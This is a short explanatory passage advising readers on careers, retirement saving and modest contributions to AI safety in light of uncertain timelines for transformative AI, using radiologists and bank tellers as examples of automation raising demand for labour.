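AI that does part of a job can increase the demand for it. American radiologists earn around $500,000 a year and their numbers have risen, though people have long predicted that AI would replace them. According to Todd, they spend only about a third of their time analysing images. Cash machines halved the number of staff a bank branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to open, and the number of bank tellers rose for 20 years before smartphone banking reduced it. Someone choosing a career should therefore expect to change jobs again. A one-year course that pays for itself in three years is safer than a six-year course that needs two decades of higher wages to recoup its cost.

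AI is a poor reason to stop saving for retirement. For someone who is 35 now and plans to retire at 65, the same curve through Ord's figures gives about a 29% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then, or 18% after the adjustment for METR's findings. Savings could also be valuable if it does arrive. Qureshi describes an economic model from Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold after AI can do everything people can, then crash years later once the technology is fully in use. If 1% of tasks always needed people, wages might keep rising instead. Nobody knows which is more likely, but someone who had spent their savings in expectation of abundance might not live through a crash that those savings could have helped them survive.

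People with ordinary jobs can contribute a little without leaving them or predicting when self-improving AI will arrive. They can give to organisations that can use the money, correct misconceptions about AI, or support politicians who would slow it down if it became dangerous.
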